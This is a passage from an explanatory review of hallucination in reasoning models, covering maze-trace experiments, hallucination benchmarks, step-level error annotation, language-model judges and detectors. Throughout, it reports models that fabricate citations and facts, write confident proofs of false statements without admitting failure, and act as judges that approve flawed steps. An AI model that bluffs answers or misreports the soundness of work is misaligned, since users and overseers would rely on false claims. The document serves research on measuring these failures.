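The content of examples can matter too. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) proposes showing a model both valid and invalid reasoning so that it can learn from the contrast. Even sound examples can mislead newer reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that models sometimes copy steps from an example because its wording resembles the question.

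In one of the paper's cases, the example divides the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. Given a question about divisibility by 22, the model then concludes that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. The paper treats this as a misapplied shortcut, but the conclusion is true if the number uses each digit once. A number divisible by 22 is also divisible by 11, so the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11, and with digits that total 36, both sums must be 18. The model would have reached a true conclusion through an invalid inference, and an answer that relied on that conclusion could still be right.

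Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further by changing the traces that models learn from. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on 30-by-30 grids. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising cell and logs each cell it opens or closes. A program can replay the log and reject it if, for instance, the search enters a wall or closes a cell that was never open.

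The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and paths but swapped the traces around, so that each maze came with the log of a search through a different one. All the models faced new mazes of the type they had trained on:

| Mazes and training traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Mazes without loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |
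| Cave-like mazes, correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Cave-like mazes, swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% |

The models with swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for a maze they solved, so q was 0 and their whole score was g. The traces still helped somehow, since a model trained on loop-free mazes and paths without traces solved only 10.0%. Mixing correct and swapped traces lowered accuracy at first, but accuracy recovered as the swapped share grew. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning.

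Further training with reinforcement learning widened the gap between correct paths and valid traces on the cave-like mazes. The model trained on correct traces went from 56.2% to 89.1% correct paths, but the valid share of the traces behind those paths fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying the two figures gives derivation accuracy, which fell from about 46% to 39%. Meanwhile, g rose from 0.20 to 0.82, so right answers depended less on valid steps after the training. On the loop-free mazes, the number of correct paths and the share of valid traces both rose.

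These results may not hold for all reasoning models. The main experiments used models with about 380 million parameters and one kind of puzzle, though the researchers report largely consistent results after further training of a model with 8 billion. A model trained on unrelated traces has to learn to find the path without using their content, but one trained on correct traces may well use it. On the loop-free mazes, nearly all the correct paths from a model trained on correct traces came with valid traces. In the recall experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, relevant facts helped Gemini 2.5 Flash but filler of a similar length did not, which also suggests that content sometimes matters.

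The maze results also show that g falls as problems get harder. In a separate experiment with less training data, a model solved 67.8% of mazes as hard as those it had trained on, and 87.9% of the traces behind its correct paths were valid. On the hardest mazes, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of the traces behind its correct paths were valid. Bad steps were more common on these mazes, and derivation accuracy fell from about 60% to 8%. Right answers were also less likely to survive bad steps, with g falling from 0.20 to 0.09.

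### Whether structured tasks cause more bad steps

Asking for a proof might itself encourage hallucination, because the request calls for an argument even when the model has none. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus included an admission that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 produced 109 of those. MathArena's BrokenArXiv tests an extreme case by asking models to prove 87 false statements based on recent research papers. A false statement has no valid proof, so any supposed proof must contain a bad step. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that models still often produced such proofs in 2026.

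However, this pressure also exists outside proofs. Lu and colleagues found that models sometimes invented facts to support errors planted in ordinary questions. In both cases, the user has assumed something false, and the model has to challenge that assumption instead of completing the task.

Claude Opus 5 provides some evidence in the other direction. Its IMO proofs were faultless, yet Anthropic found that it hallucinated factual claims slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. A model can become more accurate and also hallucinate more if it declines to answer less often. For this model, at least, a demanding structured task did not bring more hallucination than factual questions. But the tasks differ in more than structure, since a model can often derive a missing step in a proof but not an obscure date.

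A fair test would give a model the same problems twice, asking once for only the answer and once for a full derivation. Graders would then read everything it wrote and calculate the share of steps that are bad. Counting bad steps per solution would be misleading, because a longer derivation would tend to contain more of them even if each step were just as reliable.

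## Open-ended answers, where a bad claim is harder to catch

A model can reach a right answer despite a bad step only if the answer and the step are different claims. When a model replies that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the false claim is the answer, so g is 0 in the formula for answer accuracy and the whole answer is wrong.

A false claim in an open-ended answer is also harder to catch. Anyone can redo the division of 1024 by 33, and a program can replay a maze search and reject a move through a wall. "Murakami won" breaks no rule of logic or arithmetic, so a checker has to consult an outside record. The person who asked usually doesn't know the answer and so may not notice the error.

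Errors can therefore do less harm in a task where models score low than in one where they score high. As an invented example, suppose a model makes 100 errors in proofs and 100 in factual answers. If checkers catch 95 of the errors in the proofs but readers notice only 20 of the false facts, people go on to rely on 5 bad steps and 80 false claims. A proof in ordinary prose can be hard to check too. But comparing the damage hallucination does across tasks requires counting undetected errors as well as lost marks.

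Some graders don't look outside the text either. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, models produce reports and other files for simulated business projects. The language models that grade this work against a list of criteria don't have access to the sources it cites. They are instructed to judge a citation by whether it is present, precise and properly formatted, so a citation of a document that doesn't exist could pass.

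### Guessing and declining in AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures both a model's factual recall and whether it declines to answer when it lacks the facts. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions on subjects including law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools such as web search. A grading model compares each response with a stored answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

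Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmark's results page, defines the hallucination rate as:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it didn't give the correct one, not in half of all cases. The page also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

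Declining to answer has a large effect on both figures. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100, and its guesses on the others are right one time in five:

| What the model does with the 40 questions it can't answer | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines them all | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0% | 60 |
| Guesses at half | 64 | 16 | 20 | 44% | 48 |
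| Guesses at them all | 68 | 32 | 0 | 100% | 36 |

The model has the same factual knowledge in each row. Guessing raises its accuracy but lowers its net score, because a guess improves the net score on average only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a grader counted only correct answers, even a guess that was unlikely to be right would raise the expected score.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, its rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 10 out of 30, or 33%, even though it makes no more false claims.

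A model that knows little may still have a very low hallucination rate. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is tiny by current standards and probably declined most of the questions.

### The latest rates

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives results on version 1.1 for several leading models, and the benchmark's results page adds Claude Fable 5.1. The other columns follow from the definitions:

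| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Wrong answers, as a share of right and wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | about 69% | 22% | 24% | 46 |

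The accuracy for Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate for Fable 5.1 are calculated from each model's other two published figures, so rounding could change Fable 5.1's rate by a few points.

For someone who has just received an answer, the most useful column is the one that shows wrong answers as a share of all right and wrong answers. For Opus 5.5 that share is about one in five, far below the headline rate of 50%. That is still a lot of false answers, but people who ask ordinary questions should see fewer, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy.

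Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gives more right answers and many more wrong ones. Per hundred questions, Argon gives 48 right answers and 2 wrong ones, while Fable 5.1 gives 68 right and 22 wrong. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. If the harm is three times the good, Argon scores 48 − 3 × 2 = 42 and Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 3 × 22 = 2. If the harm is half the good, Fable 5.1 leads by 57 to 47.

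The newest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in mid-November. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50%, but the increase doesn't show that the newer Astra gives more false answers. The rate is calculated only over questions a model didn't answer correctly, so the denominator shrinks as accuracy rises, and only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra.

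Models have improved on the first version of the benchmark. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Grok 4 one of 64%, because GPT-5 more often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached 63% accuracy on that version with a hallucination rate of 51%. Together, these accuracy and hallucination rates mean that GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and GPT-6 Astra on about 19%.

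The rate also depends on the questions. Argon's was 15% on the first version but 4% on version 1.1, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. This may be partly because Artificial Analysis corrected questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. A sound answer to a faulty question can be marked wrong, and such cases would make up a larger share of the recorded errors for a model that makes few real ones. The other changes to the question set may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, Argon's rate on a different set of questions could be several times higher than 4%.

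### Citations and follow-up questions in HalluHard

Each AA-Omniscience question has a stored answer. Most open-ended replies contain many claims, with no stored answers to check them against, and the user often asks a follow-up question. *HalluHard* (2026) is a benchmark for this situation, with 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming that each start a conversation of several turns.

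The evaluation checks the model's claims against the sources it cites. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either of two checks. It fails the reference check if, for instance, the model cites a court case that never took place. It fails the content check if the case is real but doesn't support the claim.

An invented source can lead to more false claims when the user asks follow-up questions. Suppose a tenant asks whether they may withhold rent, and the model cites a case that doesn't exist. If the tenant then asks how the judge justified the decision, any description of the judge's reasoning will also be invented. Later steps in a faulty derivation build on an earlier error in the same way, but here the user's question prompts the model to do so.

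Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. Search makes it easier to find a real source, but a model can still misreport what the source contains. Opus 4.5 is about a year old, and newer models may well do better.

The HalluHard rate counts claims that their cited sources don't support, even if the claims are true. For example, it includes a correct description of a medical guideline if the model cites a paper about something else. The share of false claims could therefore be well below 60%.

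*HalluHard* also reports that hallucination rates vary with a claim's position in the conversation. This could happen because the model reuses its earlier errors, or because follow-up questions are often about more obscure details. Separating the two causes would require giving the model the same follow-up question after a correct first reply and after an incorrect one.

### Rates with different denominators

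It is tempting to line up 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 60% for Opus 4.5 and the 92% of o1's inequality solutions that failed at least one check. These figures come from different models, tools and questions, and they also count different things:

| Measure | What the evaluator counts | Out of | Effect of declining to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Questions without a correct answer | Lowers the rate |
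| HalluHard hallucination rate | Claims without support in a cited source | Claims the evaluator checks | Removes claims that might have failed |
| Failure to give a sound derivation | Solutions with a wrong answer or a bad step | All solutions | Counts as a failure |

Counting whole replies instead of individual claims can by itself make a hallucination rate much higher. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are hallucinations and a typical reply contains ten claims. If the errors are independent, the share of replies with at least one hallucination is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer who advertises the lower rate and a critic who reports the higher one could therefore both be telling the truth about the same model.

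The same arithmetic makes long derivations fail. A free-text answer, like a proof, can fail because of a single bad claim if the grader rejects it for one, and some graders now do. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Its 120 tasks require the kind of documents a lawyer might produce, and the graders compare each document with the source files for its task. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Some of the apparent difference between structured tasks and open-ended answers therefore comes from how strictly they are graded.

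### What longer thinking adds

Writing out steps helps most when the answer depends on intermediate results. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Step-by-step prompting brought large gains in mathematics and symbolic reasoning and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. The models were mostly ordinary ones that predate reasoning models, so the result describes an earlier generation. The contrast still makes sense, because a model can calculate a remainder step by step but can seldom work out a date of birth that way.

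*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested whether reasoning models answer factual questions better when they think for longer. Longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy, and in many cases it led to more hallucinations. Where hallucinations became rarer, this was often because the model declined more questions after thinking about them. With more thinking, some other models attempted questions they had previously declined and got many of them wrong.

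Such changes in willingness to answer can look like changes in knowledge. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions with short and with long thinking:

| Thinking | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Long, and the model becomes bolder | 44 | 36 | 20 | 64% |
| Long, and the model becomes more cautious | 40 | 5 | 55 | 8% |

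In the second row, the model may have guessed at 20 more questions and got four right. Longer thinking would look helpful to a researcher who measured only accuracy and seriously harmful to one who measured only the hallucination rate. In the third row, longer thinking has removed most of the false answers without adding any correct ones, which is useful to the reader but isn't better recall. To measure recall, a researcher could require an answer to every question at both thinking lengths, or compare only the questions the model attempted both times.

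There is good evidence that thinking can improve recall itself. When Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about the kings of Nepal, it answered both with and without reasoning, so a change in its willingness to answer can't explain why reasoning helped. This doesn't conflict with the results of Zhao and colleagues. Thinking can help a model retrieve a fact it has stored, but if it hasn't stored the fact, more thinking mainly gives it more time to settle on a guess or decline.

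Yu and colleagues set out what it would take to show that an intervention such as longer thinking trades factual reliability for better reasoning. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability and ΔF the change in factual reliability, with higher values better for both. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the smallest gain δR and the smallest loss δF that would matter. The trade-off exists if:

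ΔR > δR and ΔF < −δF

To test the effect of thinking time, both measurements have to come from the same model with the same questions and graders, and only the amount of thinking may change. Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison that established such a trade-off. They treat the question as open because a lack of suitable experiments isn't evidence that there is no harm.

The result of even a well-matched experiment would depend on how F is defined. For the bolder model in the table, F rises if it means accuracy and falls if it means the share of non-correct responses that avoid a wrong answer. A net score would fall from 20 to 8. So the researcher has to decide in advance how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

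### When a wrong middle fact ruins the answer

Some factual questions require a short derivation, and an error in one step can make the final answer wrong. Suppose a model is asked which town the director of the 1942 film *Casablanca* was born in. The director was Michael Curtiz, who was born in Budapest, but the model misremembers him as Alexander Korda, another film-maker from Hungary. Korda was born near the small town of Túrkeve, so the model answers "Túrkeve".

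The trace contains one unsupported premise, that Korda directed *Casablanca*. The claim about Korda's birthplace is accurate and the conclusion follows from the two claims, but the answer is wrong.

If the model recalls each of the two facts correctly 90% of the time, independently, it gets both right 81% of the time. Two film-makers rarely come from the same town, so g is close to 0 and answer accuracy is also about 81%. If g were 0.7, as it was for Grok 3 mini on the inequality problems, the same two steps would give the right answer about 94% of the time.

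If the user instead asks which present-day country the director was born in, the model can make the same mistake and still answer correctly, because Korda and Curtiz were both born in what is now Hungary. How often such mistakes affect the final answer depends on how many of the likely wrong intermediate facts still lead to the right one, and that can differ between two questions about the same film.

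The wording of the reply affects how easily a reader can catch a mistake. If the model writes only "Túrkeve", the reader has to look up the director and then the birthplace to find the error. If it writes that Alexander Korda directed the film and was born near Túrkeve, the reader can find the error by checking the cast and crew list. But a reader who checks only Korda's birthplace will find that the claim is true, and may trust the answer more.

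## Finding the bad step: annotation, benchmarks and detectors

To find the bad step in a trace, a checker has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, and what makes a step bad. Researchers decide these things differently, so the error rates they report are hard to compare.

### Cutting a trace into steps

Suppose a trace contains ten operations and one of them is wrong. For this same trace, 10% of the steps are bad if an annotator treats each operation as a step, 20% if each step holds two operations, and 100% if the whole trace is one paragraph counted as a single step.

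Most researchers use a simple rule to divide reasoning into steps. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts each sentence as a step. Mathematical benchmarks often rely on the blank lines between a model's paragraphs, but some models leave one after every line and others hardly use them. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of error-finding in mathematics, therefore removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones so that each paragraph would hold one complete step. Splitting by line would have been unreliable, because one logical step can take several lines and one line can hold several operations, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports.

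The size of the steps also affects which errors get recorded. DeltaBench, a benchmark of long traces, labels whole sections and leaves out some errors that the model later corrected. For *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), annotators labeled 13 DeltaBench traces sentence by sentence, including those errors. Corrected errors don't matter for judging whether the final derivation is sound, but they are needed to measure how often a model repairs its errors.

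Annotators also need a rule for labeling the steps after the first error. In one *ProcessBench* problem, the task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°. In its third step, it uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, to replace cos 208° with cos(−28°). In its fourth step, it correctly turns cos(−28°) into cos 28°, which leads to 28 instead of the correct answer, 152.

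The fourth step applies a valid rule to a wrong number, so whether it counts as an error is debatable. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by labelling only the first error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark, marks every step that builds on an error as wrong, so it would count the fourth step too. Yu and colleagues would record one invalid inference and one case of error reuse.

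### How far annotators agree

Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two annotators for chance, is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of steps on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rate. Suppose each annotator marks 10 of 100 steps as unsupported, and 7 of those steps are the same. They agree on those 7 and on the 87 that neither marked, so pₒ is 0.94. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. Each annotator accepted 3 of the 10 steps the other marked, even though they agreed on 94% of steps overall.

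In the survey by Yu and colleagues, agreement between the two annotators (kappa) ranged from 0.65 for unsupported premises, a category close to the example, to 0.86 for error reuse. The annotators agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none, in 41 of 48 traces, and in 40 of those they also agreed on its type.

Those figures measure agreement before the annotators resolved their disagreements. Shen and colleagues report much higher kappas, from 0.81 to 0.97, for FINE-CoT, the collection that supplied the remainder problem. But their annotators first discussed the difficult cases and discarded those they could not settle, so the higher figures don't show that the task was easier.

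FINE-CoT's labels also differ in that they record whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. The annotators judged 189 of the 393 traces with wrong answers to be faithful. A trace can accurately reflect a mistaken calculation, so these labels can't replace a count of hallucinated steps.

### Support and logic in factual questions

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset of step-by-step answers to factual questions, with separate labels for support and logic. One example gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures, so the concluding step passes the check on logic.

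To check a factual step, annotators read up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia and decide whether they fully support the step, partly support it, contradict it, or neither support nor contradict it. To check an inference, annotators assume all the facts are true and ask whether the conclusion follows. Five annotators label each item.

The main set has 1,002 answers with 3,360 steps, from three models that are now several generations old. In 77.3% of the answers, at least one factual step lacked full support, while only 18.5% contained a faulty inference. The models were wrong less often than the first figure suggests. When Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps, they found that 21 were true. In most of those cases, the paragraphs were relevant, but checking the claim required further knowledge.

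Annotators agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure like kappa, but for larger groups of annotators) of 0.49 for support and 0.46 for logic. Jacovi and colleagues moved the 18% of answers with the least agreement into a separate set and tested automatic checkers on the rest. The best scores were 88.4 out of 100 for support and 77.6 for logic. The checkers had more trouble with inferences than with facts, the reverse of the models that wrote the answers.

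Judging one step at a time also helped. GPT-3 scored 35.6 when it had to give a single verdict on a whole answer, and 71.9 when it judged the steps separately and a program combined the verdicts.

In GRACE, a benchmark by Pham and colleagues for reasoning over a given text, the mix of errors depended heavily on the task. In logic questions from standardised exams, at least 98% of the errors flagged by a model judge were failures of reasoning. In questions that require linking facts from several passages, at least 97% involved mishandled evidence. A checker that works well on one kind of task may therefore test for the wrong kind of error on the other.

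In GRACE's human-labelled test set, 49.5% of the traces with at least one bad step still reached the right answer. This is a direct estimate of g, the chance of reaching the right answer despite a bad step, and it isn't far below o3-mini's 0.59 on inequality problems. But Pham and colleagues chose these traces because automatic judges had disagreed about them, so g for ordinary traces could be higher or lower.

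### Locating the first error in mathematics

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote for problems from four existing sets. The model under test must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics labelled each solution, and a fourth and fifth joined if necessary until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts didn't agree, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the most debatable errors.

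The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without. A toy set of five solutions shows how it works:

| Solution | First error, according to the experts | Judge's answer | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 2 | Step 2 | Yes |
| B | Step 3 | Step 5 | No |
| C | Step 1 | No error | No |
| D | No error | No error | Yes |
| E | No error | No error | Yes |

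The judge is right on one of the three faulty solutions and on both sound ones, so F1 = 2 × 0.33 × 1 / (0.33 + 1) = 0.5. It gets no credit for flagging B as faulty, because it identified the wrong step. A judge that approved every solution would be right on two of the five but have an F1 of 0, which is why the benchmark doesn't use plain accuracy.

The labels also show how often a right answer came with an error:

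| Problem set | Level | Right-answer solutions with an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| MATH | Competition | 94 of 500 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 161 of 500 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 259 of 500 (51.8%) |

The models were 2024 versions of Qwen and Llama, so current models should do much better on the same problems. The trend with difficulty is probably more durable. If a model of that generation had answered 40% of the Omni-MATH problems correctly, its derivation accuracy would have been only about 19%.

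In December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest F1, 87.9 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. Small models used as judges still often miss the first error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested two of them on faulty solutions only. Qwen2.5-7B found the first error in 52% of the GSM8K solutions and 33% of the Omni-MATH ones. Guessing from a step's position alone would have found it in about 20%.

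Process reward models score each reasoning step, and developers can use those scores as rewards in training. These models depend on good labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that the strongest such model in its comparison was trained on a large set of step labels, while one trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

*Hard2Verify* uses stronger models and harder problems. Pandit and colleagues gave 80 recent olympiad problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the solutions. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 780 of them wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got over half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right at every step.

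When asked to find the first error in a solution, a process reward model called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. The problems in *Hard2Verify* are harder, the models' mistakes are subtler, and the annotators also marked steps as wrong if they lacked sufficient justification. Any of these differences could have contributed to the drop.

### Language models as judges

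A language-model judge receives the problem and the numbered steps, sometimes with a reference solution, and returns a verdict. Judges are cheap compared with 500 hours of expert labour, and many of the error rates in this field depend on them. Their most common mistake is accepting flawed reasoning.

*Hard2Verify* shows how lenient they can be. Pandit and colleagues publish the ordinary average and the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of sound steps a judge passes and the share of bad steps it catches. Those two figures are enough to recover the rates, on the assumption that the higher one belongs to the sound steps:

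| Judge | Sound steps passed | Bad steps caught | F1 for locating the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 52 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 21 |

GPT-4.1 approved nearly every step, including 86% of the bad ones. Pandit and colleagues describe one case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. An open model acting as judge accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

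These judges are more than a year old, and current ones are probably much better, but good evidence of that has to come from tests that contain mistakes. The panel of models that accepted all 24 of Claude Opus 5's olympiad solutions agreed with the human experts on every solution the experts graded. Those solutions were all correct, so a judge that approved everything would also have agreed with the experts.

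The same problem affects a more hopeful finding by Pandit and colleagues. They had each of the three models check its own solutions, and on most problems the share of steps it judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. However, a model that approved every step would already match the share it had written correctly. To do better, it only has to reject more bad steps than good ones, which is a low standard when 42% of the steps are bad.

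A judge may also share the errors of the model it judges, especially if the two are the same model or had similar training. A model that has learned a false theorem may use it in a proof and then approve that step. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be an example, since it caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any others. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot. Gemini also accepted 93% of the sound steps in its own solutions, compared with 85% in GPT-5's, which could reflect a shared way of reasoning or merely a familiar style.

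Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The three judges that labelled GRACE's traces all agreed on 79.2% of the steps. Two were Qwen models and the third was a Gemma model, and models from both families had also written some of the traces. Some of that agreement could therefore be shared error. This matters because the benchmark's training labels come mainly from cases where the judges agreed.

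Asking one judge repeatedly has a similar limit. Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B and found almost no improvement over a single verdict, which suggests that the model tended to miss the same errors each time. More reasoning per verdict did help, raising gpt-oss-120B's score on individual steps from 61 at low effort to 75 at high effort.

Long traces are also hard to judge. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* used a strong model to explain why physics solutions had failed. On traces of more than 10,000 tokens, the model often attributed the failure to a line of reasoning that the solver had already abandoned. Judging one line at a time didn't solve this, because the judge then lacked the context to tell whether a line was right. Another option is to ask narrower questions, as with the inequality problems, where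 each judge looks for one kind of flaw.

### Comparing several samples

Detectors that run alongside a model usually give a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Researchers rate them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

A detector with a good AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 80% of bad steps and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 30% of 10,000 steps are bad, it raises 2,400 correct alarms and 700 false ones. If only 1% are bad, it raises 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones. As models improve and bad steps become rarer, a larger share of the same detector's alarms will be false.

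One family of detectors asks the model the same question several times, on the theory that a model which is making something up will give a different answer each time. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and calculates:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all the answers mean the same thing, H is 0. SelfCheckGPT instead compares the main answer with each of the others. In one version, a small model estimates how likely each pair is to contradict each other.

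Both can fail when the answers agree for bad reasons. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small reasoning model asked to name the city where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of its four answers were New York and one was Washington, so H was 0.56, well below the maximum of 1.39 for four answers. But the reasoning traces named different companies, including Smith Barney and an apparently invented "Smith & Nance".

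In one set of tests, semantic entropy did poorly on reasoning models. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of multi-hop questions, its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.56 for six models, while SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.67 and 0.75.

Wang and colleagues propose a detector called RACE that uses the traces too. A small model first shortens each trace to the steps that lead to its answer. RACE then adds up four scores, and a higher total means a greater risk of hallucination:

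- How often the sampled traces contradict steps in the main trace, with more weight on steps that matter more to the answer.
- How much the sampled answers differ, measured with a refined version of semantic entropy.
- How poorly the main trace predicts the sampled answers.
- The share of names and other entities in the full trace that are missing from the shortened one, as a sign of speculation.

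Across seven reasoning models and four question sets, RACE's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, and it beat the other detectors in nearly every case. One exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where semantic entropy scored 0.80 and RACE scored 0.77. Most of RACE's performance came from its score for contradictions between traces, which alone came within about 0.03 of the full method in a test on five models. The score for missing entities was barely better than chance on its own. Generating and comparing the extra samples took 49% more time than a single answer.

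RACE predicts whether the final answer is a hallucination, so it can't identify which step to fix. It may also pass a false step in a trace that ends in a right answer, because it is designed only to flag wrong answers. Any method that compares samples will tend to miss a mistake the model makes every time.

### Looking inside the model

Other detectors use a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each of its layers. These may contain signs of trouble that never appear in the text. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, start from earlier findings that a model's late layers do much of its reasoning. They convert the hidden state at each late layer into a probability distribution over the next token, as if the model had stopped there, and measure how far it is from the distribution at the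 final layer. The reasoning score of step k is the average distance:

Rₖ = (1/|cₖ|) Σₜ (1/|J|) Σⱼ JSD(q_N(t), qⱼ(t))

Here cₖ is the set of tokens t in the step, J is the chosen set of late layers, and q_N and qⱼ are the distributions at the final layer and at layer j. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions with no overlap. If layer j gives two tokens probabilities of 50% each and the final layer gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.10.

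Sun and colleagues interpret a low score as shallow pattern-matching and a high one as deeper reasoning. To test this, they added irrelevant remarks to math problems. Steps where the remarks misled the model got lower scores. This shows that the score responds to one kind of distraction, but not that it measures depth of reasoning in general.

They then found three patterns in hallucinated traces:

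- The reasoning score varies more in the early steps. The measure is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 2 give 0, while 1, 4 and 1 give 0.71.
- Later steps pay more attention to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores. "Attention" here means the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one.
- In steps with extremely high scores, which often spoil a correct step just before them, the model is also less certain of its wording. Normally a higher score goes with more certainty.

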